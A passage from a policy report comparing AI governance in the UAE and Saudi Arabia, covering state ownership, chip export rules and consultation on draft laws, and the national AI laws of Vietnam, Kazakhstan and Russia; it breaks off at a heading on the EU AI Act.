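American export decisions matter even more to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia than to China. Both countries have capital, land and cheap energy, but their largest AI projects depend on American chips whose export the US government must approve. Neither country seems to have a general AI law. Their governments steer AI mainly through ownership, with state funds and royal relatives controlling the companies that build data centres, train models and invest in foreign laboratories. A ruler can change a company's direction by speaking to its chairman, without issuing a draft rule that the public could comment on.

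### Who runs AI in the Emirates

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates. Abu Dhabi, the capital, holds most of the federation's oil wealth, and its ruler, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the federal president. In January 2024 he created the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council to direct Abu Dhabi's AI research, investment and partnerships, and made his brother, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, its chair. Tahnoun is also the national security adviser and controls the AI company G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

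| Body | What it does | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council | Directs Abu Dhabi's AI research, investment and partnerships | Tahnoun, as chair |
| G42 | Builds data centres. Its subsidiary Core42 runs cloud computing and developed the Arabic model Jais | Tahnoun, as controlling owner |
| MGX | Invests state-backed money in AI, including in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Tahnoun, as chair |
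| Mubadala | Invests Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth, and owns part of G42 | Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who also sits on the council |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Trains the Falcon models | The Abu Dhabi government |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence | Trains researchers, and developed the model K2 Think | The Abu Dhabi government |

Al Mubarak also has a diplomatic role. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) describes his meetings in Washington with the American vice president and the treasury and commerce secretaries. The UAE's federal government has had a minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, since 2017, but most of the money and chips belong to bodies that Tahnoun or Al Mubarak runs.

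This concentrates executive power in an unusually personal way. An Emirati official who thought a G42 data centre was too exposed to attack would naturally warn the national security adviser, whose own company was building it.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

President Trump and Emirati leaders announced the UAE-US AI Campus during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. They planned 5 gigawatts of data centres on about 26 square kilometres. The first part, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

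People often confuse the campus with Stargate UAE, as The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) points out, and this makes the published costs hard to interpret. In January 2026, Al Olama gave a figure of more than $30 billion. Cabral's *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (2026) applies it to all 5 gigawatts, whereas Reuters applies it to the first gigawatt alone. Reuters' version is more plausible because the chips for even 1 gigawatt cost many billions of dollars.

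In May 2025, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. In July 2026, it repeated its promise of matching investments, according to *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), a statement by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. Neither the statement nor the rule BIS issued that day reproduces the 2025 agreement, so outsiders have to rely on summaries of the terms.

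The rule is much more specific. The table shows who can receive advanced AI chips in the UAE, based on the rule's text in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), and an analysis by the law firm Skadden, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026).

| Recipient in the UAE | Position since 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
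| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed until April 2027. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply to keep this status |
| Approved American AI companies and their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| MGX | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| State-owned corporations and other Emirati companies | Licence needed, unless BIS approves the company |

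The American companies include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. The exact deadline for G42 and Core42 is uncertain because BIS's introduction to the rule and Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* give 6 April 2027, but Skadden quotes 10 April from the list of approved companies.

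BIS did not define what it means to become a US company. June Park, a political economist interviewed for EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), thinks it could involve moving the headquarters, accepting an American parent company or changing the shareholders. An American parent might weaken Tahnoun's control of G42, which no Emirati court or council seems able to do. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its current status without restructuring.

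BIS issued the rule without asking for comments because American export-control law exempts such rules from notice and comment. China's ministries did take comments on their export controls that autumn.

Emiratis had no formal way to give input on the campus either. The rulers of the emirates appoint half of the 40 members of the Federal National Council, the nearest thing the country has to a parliament, and select the electoral college that chooses the other half. The council can discuss federal bills and suggest changes but cannot block them, and there is no sign that the campus required a bill. Accounts of the project mention no council debate, public hearing or published environmental study. Nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who cannot vote for the council and can lose their right to stay in the country. Public criticism is dangerous for citizens too. Computer Weekly's *Autocratic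 UAE gets democratic artificial intelligence* cites a Human Rights Watch report that the UAE has jailed scores of people under laws it uses against journalists, activists and government critics.

The public did not know where the Stargate UAE campus was. In April 2026, during the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iran's armed forces released a video that named the campus as a possible target and included a map. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location to Reuters. The campus is on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi, near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Residents may have learned from Iran's video that a nearby campus was a possible target.

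Officials began reviewing the plan soon after Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March. By September they were considering spreading the later parts of the campus across the country, building some facilities underground, adding air defences and putting the most sensitive data inside mountains. Reuters learned this from six anonymous sources. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under "continuous review". Each new site could expose another community to attack, and nobody has described a way for residents to object.

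Residents also share an electricity grid with the campus. Running at full load all year, 1 gigawatt of capacity would use 8.76 terawatt-hours, almost three times the 3 terawatt-hours that all the country's data centres used in 2025. Five gigawatts would use about 44 terawatt-hours, a quarter of the UAE's total consumption of 173 terawatt-hours. State-backed companies plan the power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together. According to The National, this coordination is a bigger advantage than the energy itself. The companies are already building a gas plant at Al Dhafra to supply data centres. It is unclear whether households or the state would bear the cost if AI companies used less power than planned.

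Little of the planned 5-gigawatt campus has been built. In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington said that construction was under way and the first chips had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reports an August interview with an executive at the builder, Khazna Data Centers. He said the company had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings within about a year of the announcement, and he expected to hand over capacity to customers before the end of 2026. The two buildings would provide 4% of the planned capacity. Zawya puts the first phase at 500 megawatts, but the other accounts put it at 200. In late October The National still could not establish how far the work had progressed, and wrote that everything after Stargate's first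 gigawatt was only planned.

### Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Humain and SDAIA

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman heads almost every body that matters for AI in Saudi Arabia. As prime minister, he chairs the cabinet. He also chairs the board of the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), the state's main authority on AI. He chairs the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's main sovereign wealth fund, and Humain, the company the fund set up in May 2025 to build data centres and develop AI models.

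SDAIA both regulates AI and promotes it. A cabinet resolution made it responsible for regulation, development, oversight and coordination, according to Mondaq's *What Saudi Arabia's AI Risk Management Framework Means For Organisations*. Its president, Abdullah Alghamdi, would find it awkward to restrict Humain, because SDAIA and the company have the same chairman. Even the kingdom's UNESCO-sponsored centre for AI ethics got its legal statute from a cabinet meeting chaired by the crown prince, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* (2026) reports.

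Saudi Arabia wants to attract foreign AI companies with its computing capacity, capital and market, according to Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026). But Humain has less secure access to chips than its Emirati rival G42. In 2025 the United States let each company buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Since then the UAE has gained its standing exemption, while Saudi Arabia still depends on a licence that American officials can revoke for a particular product or user.

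Park suggests several reasons for the gap. The UAE has closer formal defence ties with the United States than Saudi Arabia does, and a BIS officer there helps stop smuggling. Links with China do not clearly explain the gap. Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023, but Emirati state funds still invest in China.

### The Global AI Hub Law

Saudi Arabia has a formal way to comment on draft laws. The National Competitiveness Center, a government body, launched the online portal Istitlaa in 2021 to collect views from officials, companies and the public before laws are approved, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi regulator opens consultation on Global AI Hub Law*. On 14 April 2025 the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, the telecoms and technology regulator, used the portal to publish the draft Global AI Hub Law. Comments were open until 14 May, and the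 commission's notice gave an email address for questions (CST, 2025). The commission also invited investors and the general public from other countries to take part, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *CST Publishes a Public Consultation for the Global AI Hub Law*.

Inviting foreigners made sense because the bill was mainly for them. The lawyer Nick O'Connell notes in *KSA* that the term "AI" appears only in the bill's title. The bill would have created "data embassies", which Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes as private data centres that host a foreign body's data and services under a foreign country's laws. A health ministry in Africa, for instance, could store patient records in Jeddah without making them subject to Saudi law. Estonia has had a similar arrangement with Luxembourg since 2019.

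The draft had three versions of this idea. In a private hub, a foreign government would run a data centre for its own use. In an extended hub, a company would run one under the law of a foreign country, with that country's agreement. In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia would host customers' content under the law of a chosen foreign state.

The Saudi cabinet could end any of these arrangements to protect the kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty. The foreign party would then keep its legal privileges for an agreed period or for up to 120 days, depending on the type of hub, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. A government with sensitive records would therefore have to trust the cabinet not to end the arrangement or be ready to move its data within months.

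Nobody has shown what the comments changed. The accounts of the consultation quote no submission and mention no official reply. Middle East AI News calls Istitlaa "invaluable" for communications and technology laws but gives no example of a comment changing a clause. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* describes the bill as an unenacted draft, and the bill still seems to have been one in late November 2026, eighteen months after the deadline. Criticism may have stalled it, but the war or a lack of interested governments could also explain the delay.

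SDAIA's privacy rules offer slightly better evidence. SDAIA consulted on amendments in 2025, then published a revised draft on 6 October 2026 and took comments until 5 November, according to Gowling WLG's *Saudi Arabia's Proposed PDPL Implementing Regulation Amendments* (2026). A second round lets people see whether their first objections had any effect, which the CAC in China seldom allows. The revised draft would require an impact assessment for any use of personal data with "emerging technologies". But it does not define the term, and it no longer requires an assessment for products likely to cause serious harm to people's privacy.

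### Binding law and voluntary guidelines

Most Saudi documents about AI are voluntary. The binding rules that affect AI belong mainly to other fields, such as privacy, copyright and cybersecurity. The table draws on CMS, National Law Review's *Saudi Arabia Proposes Significant Data Protection Changes* (for the privacy fines) and Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia’s New Copyright Law Key Changes And Implications*.

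| Document | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Law | How organisations collect, use and transfer personal data, including for AI | Binding, with fines of up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million), or double for repeat violations |
| Copyright Law, published February 2026 | Allows AI training on lawfully acquired works if this does not unreasonably harm the owner | Binding, with fines of up to 1 million riyals, or 2 million for repeat violations |
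| AI Ethics Principles and generative AI guidelines | Fairness, transparency, privacy and human oversight | Not binding unless another law makes them so |
| National AI Risk Management Framework, 2026 | How to find, assess, treat and monitor AI risks | Guidance, with no performance benchmarks or rules for testing models |

A hospital could be fined for leaking patients' records through a chatbot. If the chatbot gave worse advice to women, the hospital would be going against the ethics principles, but these carry no penalty on their own. CMS lists no requirement that Humain test a frontier model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

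SDAIA consulted specialists and "relevant entities" in workshops on the risk framework, and studied the needs of the framework's likely users. Mondaq's account mentions no public comment period. It says the framework was published in April 2026, while Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026) reported the launch in July.

In *The Gulf's AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism*, Toukan (2025) finds the same preference for strategies and ethical guidelines across the Gulf. She accepts that flexible guidance can help innovation but warns that it can become "ethicswashing", in which a government or company uses principles mostly for show. The Emirati and Saudi national strategies both recognise ethical concerns but give economic ones more weight.

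State ownership makes voluntary principles easier to enforce but less reliable. The crown prince could order Humain to follow every SDAIA guideline faster than a legislature could pass a law. But if he told it to ignore them, customers and employees would have no statute to sue under, and SDAIA, which he chairs, would be unlikely to overrule him.

### Using AI to draft Emirati laws

The UAE also wants to use AI in lawmaking. In spring 2025 its leaders announced a system to "change how we create laws, making the process faster and more precise", and set up a cabinet unit, the Regulatory Intelligence Office, to run it. Officials would first collect federal and local laws in one place and link them to data from courts and government services. An AI system would then use the combined data to recommend changes.

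If thousands of small shops missed the same registration deadline and judges kept cancelling their fines, the system could detect the pattern and recommend a later deadline. The shopkeepers would then have influenced the law without writing to anyone. But they could not explain why they had missed the deadline, or object if the system wrongly recommended higher fines. Some problems would also be missing from the data. For example, a migrant worker who is too frightened to complain about an employer does not appear in court records.

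AI models still make mistakes, such as inventing legal references, and an error in a statute can affect many people before anyone corrects it. Outside lawyers could catch some errors if the cabinet published the drafts with the system's explanations. There is little public evidence of how well the system works or how much officials rely on it. The cabinet would still decide what to adopt, so using AI would not remove anyone's vote, but faster drafting could leave the Federal National Council less time to advise.

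### The dispute over "democratic" AI

OpenAI presented Stargate UAE as the first step towards a "democratically powered AI network", with data centres in ten countries. According to Computer Weekly, OpenAI said its models would uphold democracy, free expression and free markets, and that it wanted to get ahead of China, which might otherwise supply "autocratic AI" to governments around the world.

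The best defence of this description is that the UAE will buy advanced AI from someone, and OpenAI would rather the supplier were American. Valentin Weber, of the German Council on Foreign Relations, told Computer Weekly that greater American involvement would reduce the UAE's adoption of Chinese technology. But he also expected Chinese systems already used for public surveillance and security to remain in place for some time. Governments in the region can also run DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers, and will still be able to once Stargate opens.

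Another defence is that Emiratis are getting what they want. Haseeb Budhani, who runs a company that builds AI systems in the region, argued that governments had to get the economy right before they could improve people's lives. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that rates political systems, found that material progress had given the ruling families a high degree of legitimacy. Emiratis may well be getting what they want, and surveys find high public optimism about AI in the Gulf. But people can be satisfied without democracy, so this does not justify calling the project democratic.

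Jan Völkel, a political scientist who monitors the region for the same foundation, expected the technology to be used for surveillance. "Modern technology will be used to control and suppress citizens," he said. The head of a political advisory firm, who was broadly sympathetic to the UAE, predicted that OpenAI would adapt its models to local requirements and that existing limits on speech would also apply to the models.

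Researchers could test part of OpenAI's claim by asking its models the same questions about jailed dissidents from Abu Dhabi and from London. Identical answers would be evidence that the Emirati government had not changed what its residents can read, but would not settle Völkel's concern, because a security service could still use the same model to search intercepted messages. To rule that out, an independent party would have to check how the government uses the model. Neither OpenAI nor the Emirati authorities commented on the matter to Computer Weekly.

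The partnership has since grown. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced a deal with G42 and the state oil company ADNOC. Abu Dhabi's investment bodies also reached agreements with OpenAI on financial analysis and on AI in public administration, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026).

### Foreign pressure and residents' interests

Foreign governments and companies have changed Gulf AI policy in ways that residents have not. G42 cut its ties with Huawei in 2024 to satisfy Microsoft, which was investing $1.5 billion in G42. The UAE accepted limits on its AI links with China to get American chips, and its ambassador now tells American audiences, "We are not hedging." The threat of Iranian missiles has led officials to reconsider where to put their data centres.

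American officials mostly use this influence to keep chips away from China and attract investment to the United States. Toukan expects little American pressure for responsible AI, because the partnerships require only commercial-grade security safeguards. G42's break with Huawei does not protect Emiratis from police reading their messages if the police use American software instead.

Gulf investors' holdings are not very transparent either. MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, but Anthropic's stock market filing that October did not show how much any Gulf investor owned. None held the 5% stake that would have required disclosure.

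The US Congress is one of the few outside bodies that could investigate these deals. An Abu Dhabi company, Aryam Investment 1, bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, for $500 million. Democrats questioned whether the purchase had influenced the chip approvals, and said before the November 2026 elections that they would investigate if they won control of Congress. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that even a Democratic House was unlikely to reverse the cooperation. Still, American voters had an indirect way to get the campus deal examined, unlike people living beside the campus.

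## AI laws in Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Russia

Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Russia have each passed a national AI law, which China and the two Gulf states had not done by late November 2026. The laws went through parliaments, so anyone can look up the dates, the duties and some of the arguments. But each parliament left many important details to the government.

| | Vietnam | Kazakhstan | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
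| Draft text | Ministry draft, 29 September 2025 | Bill on parliament's website, in a file dated 27 September 2025 | Ministry draft, 18 March 2026 |
| Parliament's approval | 10 December 2025 | 29 October 2025 | 8 July 2026 (lower house) and 17 July (upper house) |
| In force | 1 March 2026 | 18 January 2026 | 1 September 2026, with parts from 1 March 2027 |
| Longest grace period | 1 September 2027, for existing systems in health, education and finance | None | 1 September 2032, for systems in use by March 2027 that keep their data in Russia |
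| What it covers | AI systems, except those solely for defence, security or encryption | AI systems | Large general-purpose models with at least 1 billion parameters |

### Vietnam's 72-day law

Vietnam's science ministry opened a public consultation on the AI law on 29 September 2025. The bill moved to its next official stage on 20 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Assembly adopted Law on Artificial Intelligence including design requirements*, so the public had about three weeks to seek changes before then. The National Assembly passed the bill on 10 December, 72 days after the consultation opened. China's CAC took 93 days to finish its 2023 rules on generative AI, even though they were only a departmental regulation.

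LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025) lists Tran Thanh Man, the Assembly's chair, as the law's signer, but the Communist Party set its direction. A statement in Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam's first AI Law to take effect from March 2026* (2025) called the law an urgent requirement "to institutionalise the Politburo's resolutions". The Politburo is the party's top leadership body, and there is no legal opposition party to campaign against its resolutions. Commenters could realistically hope to change how the law carried out the party's policy, but not the policy itself.

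VnExpress' *National Assembly passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 429 of 434 deputies voted for the law. It gives this as 90.7%, which must be a share of all deputies, including absent ones, because 429 out of 434 is 98.8%. The science minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, told the Assembly that there was broad consensus on the law's urgency. The vote is weak evidence of public agreement, since party-led organisations vet Assembly candidates. V-Dem scores Vietnam far above China for deliberation, so officials may well have argued about the bill before it reached the floor.

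Vietnam's AI law draws on the European Union and South Korea for its strict safeguards on high-risk systems, and its measures to promote the industry resemble Japan's, according to VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The law sorts AI systems by risk and requires high-risk ones to undergo a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the legal requirements. It also offers companies incentives, funding and trial schemes where they can test products under supervision, as Duane Morris' *VIETNAM* explains.

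Borrowing let Vietnam write a long law quickly, but it didn't settle what the borrowed terms mean there. Baker McKenzie (2026) found that many terms resemble those in the EU's AI Act, but the law departs from the Act in many places and leaves vague points for the government to clarify. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* likewise notes that many provisions depend on further rules. A Hanoi hospital that already uses AI to read X-rays can wait for those rules because it has until September 2027 to comply, but a start-up that launched a similar product in March 2026 presumably could not wait.

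The exemption for defence and security matters most to people who fear surveillance. If the police use face recognition only for security, the AI law does not protect the people they watch.

### Kazakhstan's duties and bans

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed Kazakhstan's AI law on 17 November 2025, nineteen days after parliament approved it, according to Asia IP's *Kazakhstan now has an AI law* (2025). EY (2025) gives 18 January 2026 as the date it came into force. The file containing the lower house's version of the bill, the Mazhilis's *Об искусственном интеллекте* (2025), is dated about a month before the approval. Its first three definitions match those in the final law, which suggests the text was stable but is little evidence about the most important articles.

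The president also controls the policy behind the law. Under Article 13, the responsible ministry must follow the "main directions" of domestic and foreign policy that he sets, and his decrees can give it further powers. Tokayev created this ministry, the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, in September 2025. It writes the detailed rules, supervises compliance and plans which parts of the economy should adopt AI first. It also decides who gets priority on the computers of a national AI platform, where companies and agencies can train and test models, so a start-up that needs the platform depends on its own regulator.

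An unofficial English translation of the law, Adilet's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the whole list of bans in Article 17. Nobody may create or run an AI system that can do any of the following:

- manipulate people into harmful decisions
- exploit someone's age, disability or social position to harm them
- score people over time by their behaviour or personal traits
- collect personal data illegally
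- use biometric data to infer such things as race, politics or religion in order to discriminate
- detect emotions without consent
- produce or spread output that other laws forbid.

The bans on scoring people and detecting emotions do not apply where another law permits these practices. A company could not score Kazakhs on their social behaviour on its own initiative, but the state could pass a law allowing an agency to do it. The last ban extends existing limits on speech to AI, so an AI system that produces text forbidden by Kazakh law is also illegal.

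Owners of AI systems must manage risks throughout a system's life and update their risk assessment at least once a year. If they find that a system might have a banned ability, they must act immediately, shutting it down if necessary. They must also put a machine-readable mark and a visible warning on AI-made images, video, audio or text that imitate real people or show events that never happened.

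The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Adopts Central Asia's First AI Law* reports that, according to the ministry, citizens should be told when AI influences a decision and may ask for an explanation. But the law gives these rights to "users", whom it defines as people who use an AI system for a particular task. If a bank's software rejects a loan application, the bank is arguably the user, and it is unclear whether the applicant counts as one. Even someone who qualifies gets an explanation in the way set out in the user agreement, which the company normally writes.

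Owners classify their own systems as minimal, medium or high risk according to what would happen if the system failed or stopped. This test suits software that runs a power grid, but it is poorly suited to a chatbot that helps someone make a weapon, because the chatbot is dangerous when it works perfectly and few people would suffer if it went offline.

Kazakhstan's law comes closest to addressing loss of control in a separate scale of autonomy. A "highly autonomous" system is one whose decisions people cannot correct or cancel, either by design or because it is technically impossible. The law does not ban such systems and leaves the rules for them to other laws. The law also has no size or compute threshold that would trigger extra requirements for the most capable models. It defines an AI model as software for "specialized tasks", which fits general-purpose models poorly.

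Kazakhstan's AI law also leaves penalties to other legislation. Article 30 provides only that violations bring liability under the country's laws, and Article 24 refers claims for damage to the Civil Code. According to Tengrinews' *Tokayev signs law on artificial intelligence*, the president simultaneously signed a companion law amending several existing acts.

### How Russia's bill became a support programme

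President Vladimir Putin sets Russia's overall AI policy through a national strategy. The version running to 2030 dates from February 2024, according to www1.ru's *Technology Development or Security?* (2025). Two years later he created a presidential commission on AI, as Business Magazine's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026) reported. On 26 November 2026 he proposed a national action plan and an updated strategy to run to 2036. Vedomosti's *Минцифры разработало правила для развития ИИ* (2026) also reports that he wants AI in every part of the economy and daily life. Under the new AI law, the president approves the strategy, so parliament has no vote on it.

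Russia had considered a much stricter law. In April 2025 the State Duma, the lower house, was discussing a draft that would have banned systems with an "unacceptable" level of risk and made developers liable for harm. By February 2026 the government was planning "flexible" rules, mainly for sensitive fields such as health care and the courts, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Government to Introduce Soft Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Market* (2026). On 18 March the digital ministry posted its own draft on the government's portal for draft legislation. The public could comment until 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development opened consultation on draft Law* (2026).

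The text that reached the Duma in June had a different title and purpose from the March draft. The table draws on KKMP's summary of that draft, Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework* (2026), www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) and Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Subject | Earlier draft, spring 2026 | Law, July 2026 |
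|---|---|---|
| Title | Fundamentals of state regulation of the fields where AI is used | Supporting the development of AI technology |
| Foreign AI | A ban on cross-border AI services | No general ban, but the government may reserve some uses for Russian models |
| Security | Federal agencies check "trusted" models, and operators test for illegal uses | Developers of "sovereign" and "national" models take security measures, which the law does not list |
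| Liability for harm | Divided among developers, operators, service owners and users | Left to later rules |
| Labels on AI-made content | Mandatory | Optional |
| Copyright in AI-made works | Included | Dropped, though providers must tell users who owns the output |

Denuo, a law firm, attributes the rewrite to the Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, a body of legal experts. The council objected that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. Those objections explain why the clauses on liability and copyright disappeared, but not why labels became optional, a change companies had an interest in. The deputy digital minister, Ivan Lebedev, later told deputies that the ministry had discussed the bill widely "with business and with state bodies". He did not mention the people who had used the portal.

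The government submitted the bill on 25 June, and the Duma passed it at first reading on 7 July. The second and third readings both took place the next day, according to the Duma's report, *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026). Deputies therefore had about a day after the first reading to turn objections into amendments.

Kommersant's *ИИ в законе* (2026) reports that Nikolai Novichkov, of the party A Just Russia, asked how small and medium-sized developers would get data, and that Irina Filatova, a Communist, found the bill's section on safety too general. Lebedev promised first proposals on safety and copyright by the autumn. Deputies rejected an amendment to make labels mandatory, according to a Moscow Times report that Charter97 (2026) republished. The Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, told ministers that deputies were in effect delegating their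 powers to the government. He said that the Duma would keep oversight and had to return to the main provisions before the end of the year.

Russia's upper house approved the law on 17 July, and the government published it on 26 July after Putin signed it, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

### Sberbank, Yandex and "national" models

The 13-article law creates two privileged types of model. A Russian company must develop every part of a "sovereign" model and be able to reproduce its training from scratch. A "national" model can include foreign components under an open licence, so a developer could build on Alibaba's Qwen. Both types must process requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres inside the country (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*). Both must also comply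 with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A 2022 presidential decree lists these values, which include patriotism and strong families.

Sovereign or national status brings a model's developer state support and access to government data. Denuo also reads the law as letting these developers train their models on lawfully obtained copyrighted works without paying the authors. From March 2027, the government can decide that only sovereign or national models may be used for certain tasks, first of all in state information systems, so a foreign model could lose its largest customers in Russia even if it remained legal there.

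Natalya Kasperskaya, who runs the software company InfoWatch and lobbies for the Russian IT industry, argued that the law would cement a monopoly of Sberbank, a state-run bank that develops the GigaChat models, and Yandex, Russia's main search company. She also complained that the law almost entirely lacks protection for citizens, such as a right to refuse AI (bne IntelliNews, *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race*, 2026). Kazakhstan's law includes that right, at least on paper. As a software executive, Kasperskaya has commercial interests, but the way the government wrote the detailed rules supports part of her case.

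Russia settled the criteria for a national model with industry over the summer, in eight working groups under a government commission and at an organisation called Digital Economy. According to Kommersant's *Модель поведения* (2026), the developer would need exclusive rights to the model's trained parameters, architecture and source code. Timofey Voronin, a project manager in the industry, estimated that this would exclude about 90% of Russian AI companies, because most build on open models. Only the largest technology groups would qualify.

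The ministry posted the resulting rules for public discussion on 27 November. Interfax's *Разработаны правила развития ИИ в России* (2026) summarises the condition for a national model differently, as requiring the developer to control the model's essential characteristics and be free to retrain it. If the full text no longer requires exclusive rights, more companies could qualify.

For either status, the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences would first check a model's compliance with the law and its "cultural context". The ministry would then review the documents and ask the security agencies to agree, and the agencies could delay an application without any public hearing. A government commission would make the final decision, and approved models would appear in a register that the ministry expects to make public.

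### How far Russian models are from the frontier

Russia has few models that could count as sovereign. The newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe tested the main Russian models and concluded that all except GigaChat were built on Qwen. According to bne IntelliNews, which reported the tests, GigaChat's developers admitted taking inspiration from DeepSeek V3, and GigaChat failed some fairly basic tasks. A newspaper's tests cannot measure precisely how far Russian models trail the leading ones. Yandex does confirm in its own documentation that it started training its Alice AI model from the weights of Qwen3-235B, which is about a tenth the size of Alibaba's largest model in 2026.

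The gap in resources is wider still. Russian companies together have $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion to spend on AI hardware, while Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned at least $635 billion of capital spending for 2026. The American figure includes more than AI hardware, but even a tenth of it would be more than 25 times the Russian total. Western sanctions have blocked sales of the best Nvidia chips to Russia since 2022. Unofficial imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, and Russia's own Baikal AI chips are not due until about 2029 or 2030. In the Moscow region, utilities that lack capacity are refusing to connect new data centres.

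The Russian law's threshold of 1 billion parameters doesn't single out frontier models. China's draft export controls use a threshold 2,000 times as high. Sergey Boyarsky, who heads the Duma's committee on information policy, nevertheless told deputies that China, the United States and Russia were the three countries in the AI race.

### AI sovereignty as a policy idea

"AI sovereignty" is the idea that a state should control the models, data and computers it depends on, so that no foreign government or company can cut off its access or influence its citizens. *How authoritarian ideas about AI governance shape global debates* (Asmolov, 2026) identifies three stories behind Russia's version of this idea. In one, countries use AI to gain power over others. In another, Western models endanger Russian culture. The last is more hopeful and presents AI as a way to make the state work better.

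The law reflects each of these stories. The requirement for Russian ownership and data centres responds to the fear of foreign power, the values check responds to the fear of Western culture, and the plans for government systems reflect the hope of efficiency. Ordinary people have little role in any of these stories. If AI is seen mainly as a contest between states, a user who asks for a right to refuse it can look like an obstacle.

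A sovereign model may make sense even when it is worse than its rivals, because a ministry that relies on an American model might suddenly lose it. Russia has already lost legal access to American chips, and in June 2026 the US government showed that it could have foreigners cut off from Anthropic's best models. Sberbank can keep GigaChat running, though the model's answers may be weaker.

A model that a Russian statute calls "national" can still depend on China. A Russian company can keep a copy of Qwen that it has already downloaded, but it relies on Alibaba to publish the next one, and China's proposed export controls would give Beijing a say in the release of the largest models. Building on Qwen would therefore replace Russia's dependence on the United States with dependence on China.

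Asmolov also argues that the Russian stories influence other countries. He draws on "reflexive control", a Soviet idea about getting others to make the choices you want by shaping how they see a situation. If people abroad come to see AI as a struggle for national survival, their governments may adopt security-driven rules without any pressure from Moscow. This is possible but hard to prove, because governments have their own reasons to want sovereignty. European officials, for example, may worry about being cut off by the United States.

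### Enforcing the laws

A statute gives people a legal duty to cite. If a Kazakh bank hides its use of AI, a customer can file a complaint or a lawsuit that quotes the article the bank broke. Saudi Arabia's AI principles are voluntary, so customers there have no such duty to cite. With a record of drafts, lawyers could also list what Russia had dropped between March and July, and reporters can check whether the Duma kept Volodin's promise to return to the law.

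Enforcing these laws against the government is much harder. Vietnamese courts cannot strike down a statute. Russia and Kazakhstan have constitutional courts, but each country's president has a large say in who sits on its court. Opposition parties are not an effective check either. Two Russian opposition deputies questioned the bill in public, which nobody could do with the CAC's rules, but they had no realistic chance of changing it by winning the next election.

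The laws also place few limits on the executive. Kazakhstan's government can avoid two of the bans by having another law passed, Vietnam's AI law does not apply to the security services when they use AI solely for security, and Russia's government will decide where foreign models may operate. Even a court that applied these provisions faithfully would have to let the government do most of what it wanted.

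## The European Union's AI Act and code of practice

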